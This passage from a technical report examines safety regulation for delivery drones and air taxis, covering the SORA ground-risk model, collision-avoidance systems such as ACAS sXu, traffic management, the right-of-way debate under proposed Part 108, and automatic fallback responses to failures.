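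SORA 2.5 is stricter than SORA 2.0 for many operations. In *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models*, del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov (2025) found that ground risk classes before mitigation had generally risen, in some cases by three points. They recommended a transition period of a few years and easier use of some mitigations. All three authors work in the drone industry, but their comparison is easy to check against the tables in the two versions. A drone like the one in the example, flying beyond visual line of sight over a suburb, is in class 6 under both versions.

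### Credit for mitigations

Each point of credit corresponds to roughly a tenfold reduction in risk.

| Mitigation | Credit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 1 or 2 points | Most people below are indoors, and the drone cannot break through a roof |
| Restrictions on time and place | 1 or 2 points | Crossing a market square only when it is nearly empty |
| Watching the ground | 1 point | The crew sees people below and steers around them |
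| Softer impact | 1 or 2 points | A parachute, or a structure that crumples |

The parcel drone weighs 12 kg, and EASA generally expects drones under 25 kg not to penetrate buildings, so shelter lowers its ground risk class from 6 to 5. A parachute that removes 90% of the remaining risk lowers it to 4. In airspace of air risk class b, ground risk classes 6, 5 and 4 correspond to assurance levels V, IV and III. With both mitigations, the designer can make a statement of compliance instead of obtaining a type certificate.

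Step 8, containment, is more contentious. It covers a drone that flies out of its planned area, often with a system that deliberately ends the flight. DroneXL's *DCRO* (2025) reported that DCRO, a group of professional operators, considers SORA's fly-away probabilities too high for trained crews with audited procedures. DCRO also warned that a termination system might fail more often than the drone itself and drop it onto a road. That risk depends on the equipment, but the general concern is sound because a safety device helps only if it prevents more harm than its false activations cause.

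### From losses of control to deaths

The classes come from a simple formula:

expected deaths per flight hour = losses of control per flight hour × area struck × population density × chance that a person struck dies

SORA defines a loss of control as any situation that planned procedures cannot handle or whose outcome depends largely on luck. Suppose a falling drone strikes an area of 65 m² where 5,000 people per km² are in the open, and everyone struck dies.

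- 65 m² is 0.000065 km², and 0.000065 × 5,000 = 0.325 deaths per loss of control.
- 1 in 1 million ÷ 0.325 = about 3 losses of control per million flight hours.

The drone may therefore lose control about once in 325,000 hours. The fleet of 20 parcel drones flies 36,500 hours a year, so it could have about one such event every nine years.

The 65 m² figure comes from SORA, which uses it for aircraft up to 3 m across. SORA uses 650 m² for aircraft up to 8 m and 6,500 m² for aircraft up to 20 m. At 6,500 m², an air taxi that crashed in its city would kill 32 or 33 people on the ground. To meet the ground target, it could lose control no more than once in 32.5 million hours.

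An operator can also calculate the area for a particular aircraft. For a span between 1 m and 8 m, EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) give this formula:

area = 0.6 × [2r × (glide + slide) + πr²]

Here r is half the span plus 0.3 m for the radius of a person. The glide is the distance the aircraft covers while descending through a person's height, 1.8 m, at 35 degrees. The slide is the distance it then travels along the ground before its energy drops below 290 joules, the model's limit for a non-lethal blow. The factor of 0.6 allows for obstacles that stop the aircraft sooner.

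For the parcel drone at cruising speed, r is 1.55 m, the glide is 2.6 m and the slide is 8.8 m, which gives an area of about 26 m². At the suburb's actual density of 1,500 people per km², the target would then allow 26 losses of control per million hours. The drone stays in the same class, however, because 26 m² is still too large for the 1 m column. A design just over a threshold can benefit more; in EASA's example, an aircraft 3.4 m across has a calculated area of 62 m², so its operator may use the 3 m column.

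The same method gives an area of about 900 m² for the air taxi, without the obstacle factor, which applies only to smaller aircraft. That would mean four or five deaths on the ground per crash, about as many people as the aircraft can carry. The formula doesn't account for fire, and a crash that sets a large battery alight could endanger people well outside that area.

The model is also coarse in places. In comments on the guidelines published by EASA, the Drone Industry Association Switzerland pointed out that the calculated area jumps when the aircraft's size increases from 1.00 m to 1.01 m. Each population density class covers a tenfold range. EASA associates assurance level IV with less than one loss of control in 10,000 hours. For a drone with a calculated area of 65 m² and 90% of people indoors, that rate just meets the ground target at 1,500 people per km². At nearly 5,000 people per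 km², in the same class, it would produce about three times as many deaths as the target allows.

### What a roof and a parachute change

With everyone outdoors and no parachute, the worked example allowed about 3 losses of control per million hours. SORA estimates that people spend at most 10% of their time outdoors. If roofs protect them the rest of the time, the permitted rate rises to about 31 per million hours. A parachute that removes 90% of the remaining risk raises it to about 310 per million hours, or one every 3,250 hours. The fleet of 20 drones could then have 11 losses of control a year and still meet the target.

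At that point the safety case depends mostly on the parachute. Suppose it opens 95% of the time, and a person struck by the drone under an open parachute has a 5% chance of dying. The overall chance of death is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 9.75%, which is only just low enough to earn one point. Two points require a 99% reduction, which is impossible if the parachute fails to open more than 1% of the time. EASA also does not accept a design in which a single failure both causes the loss of control and weakens the parachute. For two points, any device that needs activating must activate automatically.

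SORA counts only deaths. According to research cited by EASA, an impact with a 30% chance of causing serious injury has about a 10% chance of causing death. A parachute could therefore earn its point even if about 30% of the people struck by the aircraft were seriously injured.

Average densities can also understate the number of people exposed during the delivery itself. A suburb with 1,500 residents per km² and 10% of them outdoors has 150 exposed people per km². One person standing in a 200 m² garden is equivalent to 5,000 exposed people per km², 33 times as many. At 15 m, the drone is also too low for its parachute to open. Some of the people exposed during deliveries are customers who have accepted the risk, but others are their children, guests or neighbours.

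### Where the people are

The density figure usually comes from a census, which records where people live. EASA's *Guidelines on static population density data* (2025) warn that maps based on this data are more reliable at night than during the day and can badly understate the number of people in parks, stations, shopping areas and sports grounds. On a sunny Saturday, the most dangerous route through a suburb may be the one across a park, even though it looks safest on the map. EASA therefore recommends adding land-use maps to identify places where the census figures are likely to be misleading.

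The maps can also overstate the risk. In *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, Cernan, Denele and Markert give the example of a house with five residents. The population density is 5 people per km² when measured over a square kilometre, but 125 in the 200 m grid squares recommended for low flights. SORA uses the most densely populated part of the flight area, so one house can raise the risk class of an otherwise nearly empty route. Cernan et al. propose averaging such a square with its neighbours.

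Many operators would rather use the average population density along the route. Cernan and colleagues report JARUS's reply that averaging suits passengers, who are exposed for the whole flight, but not people on the ground, who are exposed only when the aircraft is overhead. Using the peak density gives some protection to people under the most densely populated part of the route, whom an average over fields and houses would hide. This partly addresses individual risk, although the method's target is set per flight hour.

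### Ten thousand drones

A company that flies 10,000 drones for ten hours a day logs 36.5 million flight hours a year. If it meets SORA's ground target exactly, it can expect to kill 36 or 37 people a year. If the drones fly over 20 million people, the average individual risk is about 1.8 in a million per year, which is above the Dutch limit. If they all fly over one urban area of 5 million people, the risk is four times higher.

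Jiang and colleagues' central objection is that, in the European and American frameworks they reviewed, regulators assessed each operation or hazard without adding up the risk that many flights a year bring to the same place. They examined an earlier version of SORA, which had no numerical population bands. Version 2.5 added them, but still sets its target per flight hour.

The problem is worst when each operator argues that it is overhead only briefly. Suppose 60 companies each send a drone across the same market square for a different minute of every hour. Each could claim only a sixtieth of the full exposure, yet the square always has a drone above it. EASA advises authorities that accept such arguments to consider the effect on cumulative risk, but it sets no yearly limit.

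Actual deaths could plausibly be far fewer than the target allows, because SORA's assumptions are cautious. It treats most impacts as lethal, uses the peak population density, and assumes a standard area more than twice the one calculated for the example drone. But nobody can know how large this margin is without accident data from large fleets, and daytime crowds missing from the census reduce it.

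Crewed aviation also uses rates per hour, and its deaths also increase with traffic. But a rate that was tolerable for a few thousand light aircraft flying mostly over open country may not be tolerable for a fleet that crosses the same suburb every few minutes.

A third reply is that drone deliveries have safety benefits, because some would replace car journeys, which also kill people. With ten-minute flights, this fleet could make 219 million deliveries a year, so 36.5 deaths would mean one for every 6 million deliveries. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles, so a 12 km round trip by car causes very roughly one death per 12 million trips. At exactly SORA's target, the drone would be about twice as dangerous as the car. A drone ten times safer than the target would save lives overall, though fewer where it replaced a van that delivers many parcels on one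 round.

PwC's *UK Drone regulations and net risk* recommends this kind of approach, in which regulators weigh overall risk and focus on the most beneficial uses. The argument is persuasive for a drone carrying blood to a hospital but weaker for one delivering hot meals, because the customer gets the benefit while the neighbours bear part of the risk. A regulator could keep the hourly target and add a yearly limit on individual risk in each neighbourhood, covering all operators combined. It would then need to know how much every operator flies over each area.

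### Airworthiness targets for air taxis

EASA's special condition for small aircraft that take off vertically has two categories. Air taxis fall into the Enhanced category, which covers aircraft that carry paying passengers or fly over congested areas. Each catastrophic failure condition in these aircraft may occur at most once in a billion flight hours, the same limit as for airliners, however few people are on board. The aircraft must also be able to fly on to a suitable landing site after a failure such as the loss of a motor.

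Aircraft in the Basic category need only be able to make a controlled emergency landing. Their limit depends on the number of passenger seats: one in 10 million for up to one passenger, one in 100 million for two to six, and one in a billion for seven to nine. The four-seat air taxi belongs in the Enhanced category. If its owner flew it privately over farmland, it could qualify for Basic, with a limit ten times looser. The category therefore depends partly on who is below the aircraft, which has never been a factor in airliner certification in this way.

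The FAA treats powered-lift aircraft as a special class and bases their certification criteria on its existing rules for aeroplanes and helicopters. The criteria for Joby's piloted air taxi require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", with the numerical limits left to guidance. The FAA has been more willing than EASA to accept a controlled emergency landing after a loss of thrust. That may be reasonable over open country, but in a dense city an aircraft making a controlled landing away from a prepared pad can still hit people.

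Unmanned aircraft that need certification have a wider range of limits. The JARUS guidance reviewed by Jiang and colleagues limits each catastrophic failure condition to one occurrence in a million hours for the simplest light aircraft, and one in a billion for those comparable to airliners.

Meeting a safety target for passengers does not guarantee an acceptable risk to people on the ground. Suppose the air taxi has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, the number regulators assumed when they first derived the one-in-a-billion limit, and each is exactly at that limit. The air taxi would then crash on average once in 10 million hours. With SORA's standard area of 6,500 m², that crash rate would cause 3.25 deaths on the ground per million hours, more than three times the SORA target. With the calculated area of 900 m², it would cause 0.45, which meets the target. The safety case therefore needs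 a separate argument about risk to people on the ground, with a better estimate of what a crash would do to a city street.

The proposed Part 108 relies on its five population-density categories for flights without passengers. Dronedesk's *FAA Part 108 vs EASA SORA 2.5 vs UK CAA SORA*, a guide from a software vendor, notes that the FAA would define these categories, whereas under SORA operators work through a ten-step assessment. Fixed categories are quicker to apply and harder to manipulate. But SORA gives operators more reason to fit a good parachute, because doing so lowers the ground risk class.

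### Helicopters, cars or airliners

The table below compares existing forms of transport whose safety an air taxi might be expected to match. It uses rough American figures for cars and helicopters and, for airliners, the design budget of one crash from system failures in 10 million flight hours. Each row covers trips of 25 km, which take the air taxi 12 minutes. The last column assumes 1,000 air taxis, each making 15 flights a day.

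| Standard | Per 10 million trips | Per year for 1,000 air taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopters, about 0.7 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | 14 fatal crashes | 8 fatal crashes |
| Cars, a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles | 2 deaths | 1 death |
| Airliner design budget | 0.2 crashes | 1 crash in nine years |

The rows are not strictly comparable. One air taxi crash can kill everyone on board as well as people below, and the airliner budget leaves out weather, collisions and human error. But the gaps between the rows are wide enough that the ranking is fairly reliable.

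Helicopters do the job most similar to that of air taxis, and their passengers accept the risk. But helicopters make few flights. At the helicopter fatal accident rate, a fleet of 1,000 air taxis would have a fatal crash every six or seven weeks, and a city would be very unlikely to allow that to continue.

The argument for using car travel as the safety benchmark is that many passengers would otherwise drive. If an air taxi is safer than the car journey it replaces, a stricter standard that keeps it out of service would lead to more deaths. This argument doesn't apply to passengers who would otherwise have taken a train, and it doesn't justify exposing people under the route to a new danger.

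The airliner standard suits passengers who buy a ticket and cannot judge the aircraft themselves. It also reflects a widespread view that one accident with many deaths is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents. Jiang and colleagues describe how some countries build this view into their limits for hazardous plants. Britain's risk-neutral rule requires an accident that kills at least ten people to be ten times rarer than one that kills at least one, while the Dutch rule requires it to be 100 times rarer. An air taxi that fell on a crowded street could kill many people, which a parcel drone would almost never do. Giving extra weight to such accidents supports a stricter standard for the air taxi than for the drone, even where the expected number of deaths per hour is the same.

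## Avoiding other aircraft and obstacles at low altitude

A parcel drone that hits a helicopter could kill everyone aboard. According to *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Riedel, 2025), the relevant standards treat any collision between an unmanned and a crewed aircraft as fatal, however light the drone. When a drone flies beyond its operator's sight, sensors and software have to find other aircraft and steer clear of them, a function called detect and avoid.

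### Three layers of separation

Detect and avoid is only part of what keeps aircraft apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes three layers. Strategic separation means planning routes that do not conflict. Tactical separation means keeping aircraft a set distance apart in flight. Collision avoidance is a manoeuvre made when the first two layers have failed, usually in the final minute before a possible collision.

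| Layer | Airliner under air traffic control | Parcel drone at 80 m |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic separation | Flight plans and height rules, such as odd altitudes for eastbound aircraft and even ones for westbound | Drone operators share planned routes with one another, but helicopters and gliders usually take no part |
| Tactical separation | Controllers instruct the crews | Usually no controller, so the operator or the drone has to notice other traffic and keep away from it |
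| Collision avoidance | Equipment on board tells the pilots to climb or descend | Software on the drone, if it has any |

Katz and colleagues estimate that jet transports have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours under this system, or one every eight or nine years at present traffic levels. The last layer accounts for only part of that low rate. Simulations suggest that the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), the standard equipment on airliners, cuts the risk about eightfold when only one of the two aircraft carries it. A drone that relied on an eightfold reduction alone would have a far higher collision rate than airliners unless it rarely met other aircraft.

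A small unmanned aircraft flying below 400 feet (122 m) may meet many other aircraft. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists helicopters, small planes, gliders and crop dusters among those that often fly at these heights. Many aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position about once a second through ADS-B, which uses a transmitter ("ADS-B Out") and a receiver ("ADS-B In"). But US rules do not require a transmitter on gliders and balloons built without an electrical system, or on crop dusters and helicopters that stay low and outside the airspace where transmitters are compulsory. Police and military aircraft may also switch theirs off for sensitive missions.

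By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for BVLOS flights, and most of them relied on ADS-B In. A drone with only a receiver cannot detect an aircraft that is not transmitting.

### How detect and avoid works

Suppose the parcel drone meets a helicopter that broadcasts nothing. Its system has to complete five steps:

1. Sensing: a camera, microphone or radar picks up something that may be an aircraft.
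2. Tracking: software links successive readings and estimates the object's position and velocity.
3. Predicting: software projects both flight paths forward and finds how close the two aircraft will come, and when.
4. Alerting: if the predicted distance is too small, the system declares a conflict.
5. Manoeuvring: the drone, or a person commanding it, changes course or height.

Each type of sensor has weaknesses. The people GAO interviewed said that cameras confuse aircraft with birds and that microphones pick up wind and road traffic. Ground radar works at night, but its range can be short and it is hard to move. Every onboard sensor also adds weight, which makes the drone more dangerous if it hits something.

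The usual prediction assumes that the other aircraft keeps a constant velocity. If r is its position relative to the drone and v its relative velocity, then

time to closest approach = −(r · v) ÷ |v|²

For example, if a helicopter is 1,000 m ahead and 100 m to the right, flying the opposite way on a parallel path at a closing speed of 90 m/s, the formula gives 11 seconds to the closest approach, when the two aircraft will be 100 m apart. If the tracker's estimate of the helicopter's sideways speed is off by 5 m/s, the real gap could be as small as 45 m.

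Engineers at Amazon's drone delivery business studied how a drone should manoeuvre when it has poor information about nearby aircraft. In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026) write that a drone can reliably detect aircraft that lack ADS-B only within a kilometre, which leaves seconds to decide. The drone must also stay within a few tens of metres of its planned path, or it may run into buildings or other drones. The engineers therefore considered a manoeuvre that is preset except for its direction. The drone moves to the edge of the permitted space, stays there until the danger has passed and then returns to its path.

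A drone that uses a camera to avoid an intruder is better off leaving the plane that contains both aircraft's directions of travel, by the shortest route. A camera measures direction much better than distance, so the point where the intruder will pass is uncertain, and the errors lie mostly in that plane. If a helicopter is crossing the drone's path and both are flying level, the plane is horizontal and the drone should climb or descend. In simulated encounters with crewed aircraft, this policy substantially outperformed flying directly away from the point where the intruder was expected to pass.

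A manoeuvre can also cause a collision. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany. A controller had told one crew to descend, while TCAS told that crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. Riedel reports that an encounter is more dangerous when two equipped aircraft do not coordinate than when one manoeuvres and the other flies straight on.

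### Well clear and the risk ratio

International rules require pilots to keep "well clear" of other traffic but don't give a distance, and software needs one. For small drones, a standard from the American body ASTM defines well clear as a cylinder around the aircraft with a radius of 2,000 feet (610 m), extending 250 feet (76 m) above and below. A smaller cylinder, with a radius of 500 feet (152 m) and extending 100 feet (30 m) above and below, defines a near mid-air collision. Larger unmanned aircraft need more room, and one American standard uses 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically for en-route encounters with aircraft that broadcast their position.

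The risk ratio measures how much a system helps:

risk ratio = near collisions with the system ÷ near collisions without it

The two counts come from the same set of encounters. If 10,000 encounters in a simulation end in a near collision without the system and 1,800 do with it, the risk ratio is 0.18. The 1,800 includes any near collisions that the system's own manoeuvres cause.

The ASTM standard allows a risk ratio of at most 0.18 for near collisions with aircraft that broadcast their position, and 0.30 for those that do not. The limits for losing well clear are 0.40 and 0.50 respectively. A drone that just meets the 0.30 limit would still have three in ten of the near collisions it would have had with no system. SORA's limits are 0.66 in air risk class b, 0.33 in class c and 0.1 in class d.

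The risk ratio therefore cannot establish by itself that an operation is safe. A drone that would collide with a crewed aircraft once in a million hours without avoiding action needs a ratio of 0.1 to meet SORA's target for uncontrolled airspace, which is one collision in 10 million hours. The same drone would meet the target without any avoidance system over a quiet valley where it would collide once in 20 million hours. The operator has to know how many aircraft fly in the area, and those that broadcast nothing are also the hardest to count.

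### ACAS sXu

TCAS uses hand-written rules, and small changes to them can have effects that are hard to predict. Its successor, ACAS X, is a family of systems whose developers state what they want to avoid and let a computer work out the best action. ACAS sXu is the version for small drones.

The developers model an encounter as a series of moments. At each moment the system can do nothing or choose a manoeuvre, and the model gives the probability of each situation that could follow. The developers assign a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to a manoeuvre. The computer then works backwards from the end of the encounter to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in each situation.

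Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and a manoeuvre a penalty of 1. If manoeuvring would cut the chance of a near collision from 0.5% to 0.1%, the expected penalty is 5 points for holding course and 2 for manoeuvring, so the drone should manoeuvre. If it would cut the chance from 0.05% to 0.01%, the expected penalties are 0.5 and 1.1, so the drone should hold its course. A computer stores the results in a large table before the flight, and the drone looks up its situation as it flies. Researchers have also compressed such tables into neural networks, which have to be checked differently.

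ACAS sXu can command turns as well as climbs and descents. It needs an ADS-B receiver, plus another sensor wherever aircraft without ADS-B may appear. Its standard prohibits the drone from carrying a transponder or ADS-B Out, to prevent dangerous uncoordinated manoeuvres. Crewed aircraft are meant not to detect the drone, so that only the drone takes avoiding action. Riedel warns that a bright strobe light could undermine that assumption by making the drone visible.

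Riedel lists the standard as applying above 400 feet, but the parcel drone cruises at 262 feet, so the standard is not ready to use for that drone as it stands. FAA officials told GAO that adapting the technology for BVLOS drones was at an early stage.

To test this kind of logic, researchers extract the features of encounters, such as speeds, turns and climb rates, from recordings of real air traffic and build a statistical model that generates new encounters with similar features. They simulate each encounter with and without the system and calculate the risk ratio. Developers need millions of runs because near collisions are rare and come in many forms. According to *ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, the ACAS X family has been through billions of simulated flight hours.

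Flight tests could never cover that many cases, but they are still needed to check that the simulation resembles the real system. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, argues that validation studies have given too little attention to sensor errors and to differences in how pilots respond. The criticism matters most for drones that rely on cameras. If a real camera misses helicopters against dark trees but the simulated camera never does, even a billion simulated hours are little evidence that the drone will avoid them. *Conduct Safety Risk Management Analysis on sUAS DAA Systems*, a report by ASSURE, a university research group that works for the FAA, found limited real performance data on detect-and-avoid systems and no standard measures of their reliability.

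### The time available for a decision

Suppose a parcel drone at its maximum speed of 30 m/s and a helicopter at 60 m/s are flying head-on at the same height. They close at 90 m/s, so from 2 km apart they have about 22 seconds before they meet. If the drone tries to escape by descending 30 m at 5 m/s, the descent takes 6 seconds. The other times in this table are also illustrative.

| Step | Takes | Time gone | Distance left |
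|---|---|---|---|
| Track the helicopter over several readings | 3 s | 3 s | 1,730 m |
| Predict the conflict and raise an alert | 1 s | 4 s | 1,640 m |
| Remote pilot notices the alert, understands it and sends a command | 10 s | 14 s | 740 m |
| Drone starts to descend and drops 30 m | 7 s | 21 s | 110 m |

The helicopter comes within 152 m of the drone, the limit for a near mid-air collision, half a second before the drone finishes descending. Without the remote pilot's step, the drone would finish with about a kilometre to spare.

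Ten seconds is a plausible response time for a remote pilot. TCAS allows five seconds for a trained airline pilot who is in the cockpit and only has to follow an instruction. A remote pilot may be looking at another screen, and the alert and the command both have to travel over a radio link. Each second of delay reduces the separation by 90 m.

If the drone first detects the helicopter at 1 km, about the best range Callari and colleagues expect without ADS-B, it has only 11 seconds in total. The automatic steps in the table take all 11 seconds, so removing the person is not enough, and the drone must also track or descend faster. It cannot stay well clear, because descending 76 m from a height of 80 m would take it almost to the ground.

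People can still help when they have more warning. A broadcast received from 5 km away gives about 55 seconds. GAO visited a delivery company whose staff watch ADS-B traffic in an operations centre and steer drones away from it. Much of the technology on the market still relies on a person to choose the manoeuvre, which suits traffic that broadcasts its position from a distance. When a helicopter appears at 1 km, the decision has to be automatic, and people influence it by setting the rules beforehand.

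At 450 m, the air taxi flies above most drones, and controllers can direct it in some airspace. But it closes with an oncoming helicopter at about 116 m/s, so the two are 17 seconds from collision when they are 2 km apart. With passengers on board, the air taxi can't drop as abruptly as a small drone can. It also passes through the drones' airspace on every takeoff and landing.

### Drone traffic management

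Air traffic controllers could not talk to thousands of delivery drones, so the FAA plans to leave most of the coordination to industry. Under unmanned aircraft system traffic management (UTM), the FAA sets the rules and companies exchange flight plans through software.

Before a parcel drone takes off, its operator describes the route as a chain of airspace blocks, each with a start and end time. A service compares these blocks with those of other operators. If two overlap, one operator changes the route or waits. In flight, the service checks that each drone stays within its blocks and warns the other operators if one strays. Wing and Flytrex share airspace around Dallas as part of a trial of this approach, and the FAA reports that the companies there have largely managed to govern the system themselves.

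Drone traffic management mainly resolves conflicts between drones whose operators participate in the system. A crop duster pilot, for example, does not file a flight plan with it. According to Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges*, Wing and the helicopter maker Robinson disagree about the roles of advance planning and in-flight adjustments.

The FAA proposed a companion rule, Part 146, to oversee the companies that run such services, which it calls automated data service providers. Badgi points out that safety would then depend on a network of software, people and services instead of mainly on the individual aircraft. AVweb's *BVLOS is Growing. Are We Ready to Share the Skies?* describes this as a huge structural shift for crewed aviation, because safety would depend less on the judgement of pilots in the cockpit.

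The network could also introduce failures that affect several layers, or many drones, at once. Suppose planning leaves a conflict unresolved on one flight in 1,000 and avoidance in flight fails one time in ten. If these failures are independent, both occur on one flight in 10,000. But if both layers depend on satellite positioning, and interference disables them together on one flight in 2,000, that shared fault alone causes five times as many double failures as independent failures would.

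ADS-B also depends on satellite positioning, so jamming can make flight plans inaccurate and remove warnings of nearby aircraft at once. A camera or radar would keep working, which is a good reason to carry one even where every aircraft broadcasts its position. If a large service provider has an outage, hundreds of drones might turn back or land within the same minute, on routes that nobody has checked for conflicts with one another.

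### Collisions with a crane and between two eVTOLs

In October 2025 two Amazon delivery drones struck a crane in Arizona. Cranes do not broadcast their position, and they can go up or swing round after an operator has surveyed the route. An obstacle map is only useful if someone updates it as often as building sites change. Any gap in the map affects every drone that uses it, so after one collision the operator has to stop or reroute the others immediately.

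Detect-and-avoid standards deal mainly with other aircraft. ACAS sXu can represent terrain and obstacles as stationary traffic, but its developers did not optimise it to avoid them, and it prioritises real aircraft. This priority is sensible because hitting a helicopter is usually more serious than hitting a crane, but a drone that descends 30 m to escape a helicopter may end up at the height of a crane. A European document on very low flight covers obstacles, wildlife, weather and people on the ground. When Riedel reviewed the field in April 2025, nobody had turned that document into a standard for an actual system.

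A month before the crane accident, two eVTOLs from the Chinese company XPeng collided at a rehearsal for an air show. Display aircraft deliberately fly much closer together than any well-clear distance, so a detect-and-avoid system with ordinary settings would raise alerts constantly. Safety depends instead on the planned spacing and how accurately each aircraft keeps to it. Because displays are unusual operations, the accident is weak evidence of how often air taxis would collide in service. But air taxis queuing for the same landing pad would also fly close together by design, and their operator would need a separate safety argument for that part of the flight.

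### Who should give way

Current US rules require small drones to give way to all other aircraft. The proposed Part 108 would partly reverse this. As the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarises it, drones would have right of way over crewed aircraft except:

- when the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out or another approved device;
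- in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports;
- when the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- over the most densely populated areas, known as Category 5.

Drones would need to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of a glider without a transmitter would have to keep out of the drone's way.

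More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed right of way. Many objected that pilots cannot in practice yield to drones, and the standards for small drones support this objection. The ASTM standard and ACAS sXu both assume that a pilot cannot see a drone of this size, and the FAA would not let Part 108 drones transmit ADS-B Out. Drones broadcast an identification signal called Remote ID, but its range varies greatly and it was not designed for collision avoidance. Over open country, a drone without a suitable sensor could therefore collide with a glider without a transmitter because neither would detect the other, and the right-of-way rule would only determine who was at fault.

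General aviation groups also object to the burden on existing users. Some aircraft have no electrical system to power a transmitter, and some pilots fear that the authorities would use the broadcasts to enforce noise rules. The groups told GAO that the safest arrangement is for drones to carry both an ADS-B receiver and a second type of sensor. They argue that newcomers to the airspace should bear the burden of avoiding those already in it.

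Drone companies reply that ADS-B is the most effective technology available, while cameras and microphones are heavier and less dependable. Some manufacturers think even the limited requirement to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position is unrealistic, and would prefer more crewed aircraft to carry transmitters. Reliable Robotics, which is developing large automated aircraft, supports giving right of way to aircraft with ADS-B Out and has suggested rebates to help owners buy it, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026).

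As the industry argues, broadcasts give much earlier warning. A helicopter whose signal arrives from 5 km away gives about 55 seconds of warning, compared with 11 seconds for one that isn't broadcasting and is first detected at 1 km. But a transmitter can fail, hills can block its signal, and some police and military aircraft will keep theirs off. The FAA itself told GAO that aircraft without ADS-B would have difficulty giving way when it commented on a similar proposal from an advisory committee in 2022.

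Badgi also objects that the proposed rule relies on population density, which indicates how many people a falling drone could hit but not how many aircraft are nearby. Crop dusters work over nearly empty fields, where the rule would not require drones to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position. Badgi recommends requiring drones to detect such aircraft wherever there is a meaningful chance of meeting one, along with a long-term effort to equip more of them to broadcast. This would fit the risk better than a rule based on population density, though the FAA would first need good data on where these aircraft fly.

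In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments for 14 days and asked seven questions:

1. Which alternatives to ADS-B Out exist today, and can they warn the user of a fault?
2. Do they have approval for the same purposes as ADS-B Out, and can they keep the user anonymous?
3. How soon after the approval of a standard could they reach the US market?
4. Should they meet the same performance requirements as ADS-B Out?
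5. Could an existing industry standard apply to them?
6. What are the drawbacks of requiring a fault indicator?
7. Are there other ways to make crewed aircraft electronically detectable?

All seven concern equipment for crewed aircraft, and none covers what drones should be able to detect. The FAA may therefore be leaning towards cheap portable transmitters. Most of the people GAO interviewed supported the idea, but tests showed that the signal can weaken considerably depending on where the device is in the cockpit. The FAA missed its 7 December deadline for the final rule (Ryan, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 8 December 2026), so for now drones must still give way to everyone.

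## Automatic fallback when no pilot is aboard

Detect and avoid deals with hazards outside the aircraft. When a part fails on board or a network goes down, a pilotless aircraft also needs a fallback, a response its designers chose in advance and that it can carry out without help.

### Safe end states

A fallback should bring the aircraft to a safe end state, in which it has stopped moving and nobody has to do anything more to prevent harm. A car with a fault can often reach that state by pulling over, but an aircraft has to land first.

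An airliner can usually fly on to an airport, because it can stay in the air on one engine and carries fuel for a diversion. The parcel drone can land on almost any clear patch of ground, or its operator can crash it deliberately. The air taxi has fewer places to land, because few open spaces in a city have room for an aircraft 12 m across, and those that do, such as parks and squares, tend to have people in them. A deliberate crash would kill its passengers, and its reserve allows only three minutes of hovering to find a better site.

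Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has six propellers and weighs about 83 pounds (38 kg). It drops parcels from the air, and the FAA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025) notes that it touches the ground away from its base only in a "safe contingent landing". FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* explains that unexpected weather, obstacles or traffic can trigger this landing, as can several simultaneous system failures. The drone switches to vertical flight, scans the ground for a clear spot and lands there. The Washington Examiner's *FAA investigating Amazon after drone cuts internet cable* quotes Amazon likening this to an airliner diverting because of the weather. The comparison is generous, because an airliner diverts to a runway that people have inspected, while the drone has to judge unfamiliar ground with its own sensors, possibly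 after a failure.

The landing itself can also go wrong. In February 2025 Amazon tested the MK30 drone's landing in Oregon with a cart deliberately placed in the delivery area. While the MK30 hovered, an employee flew another drone above it. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. Amazon reported no mechanical fault. Because the test was designed to be difficult, it is weak evidence of how often such landings fail in service. But in this test, avoiding one hazard led the drone into another, and the drone did not stay in its safe end state after reaching it.

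### Responses to five failures

| Failure | Usual automatic response | What it presumes | Where it fails over a dense city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Wait a few seconds, then fly home, continue or land at a preset site | Navigation works and the preset route is still clear | Nobody can warn the aircraft about a closed pad or a police helicopter |
| Loss of satellite navigation | Use inertial sensors, cameras or ground beacons, and land early | The aircraft notices that its position is wrong | Signals reflect off buildings and give plausible but false positions |
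| Loss of a motor or battery | Spread the load over the others and land at the nearest suitable site | The fault stays in one unit | Suitable sites are few, and landing takes the most power |
| Closed landing site | Break off the approach and fly to another pad | The other pad is open and within reach | The same weather or traffic may have closed it too |
| Bad sensor data | Compare sensors and reject the odd one out | The sensors do not fail together | The aircraft is too low to have much time to notice |

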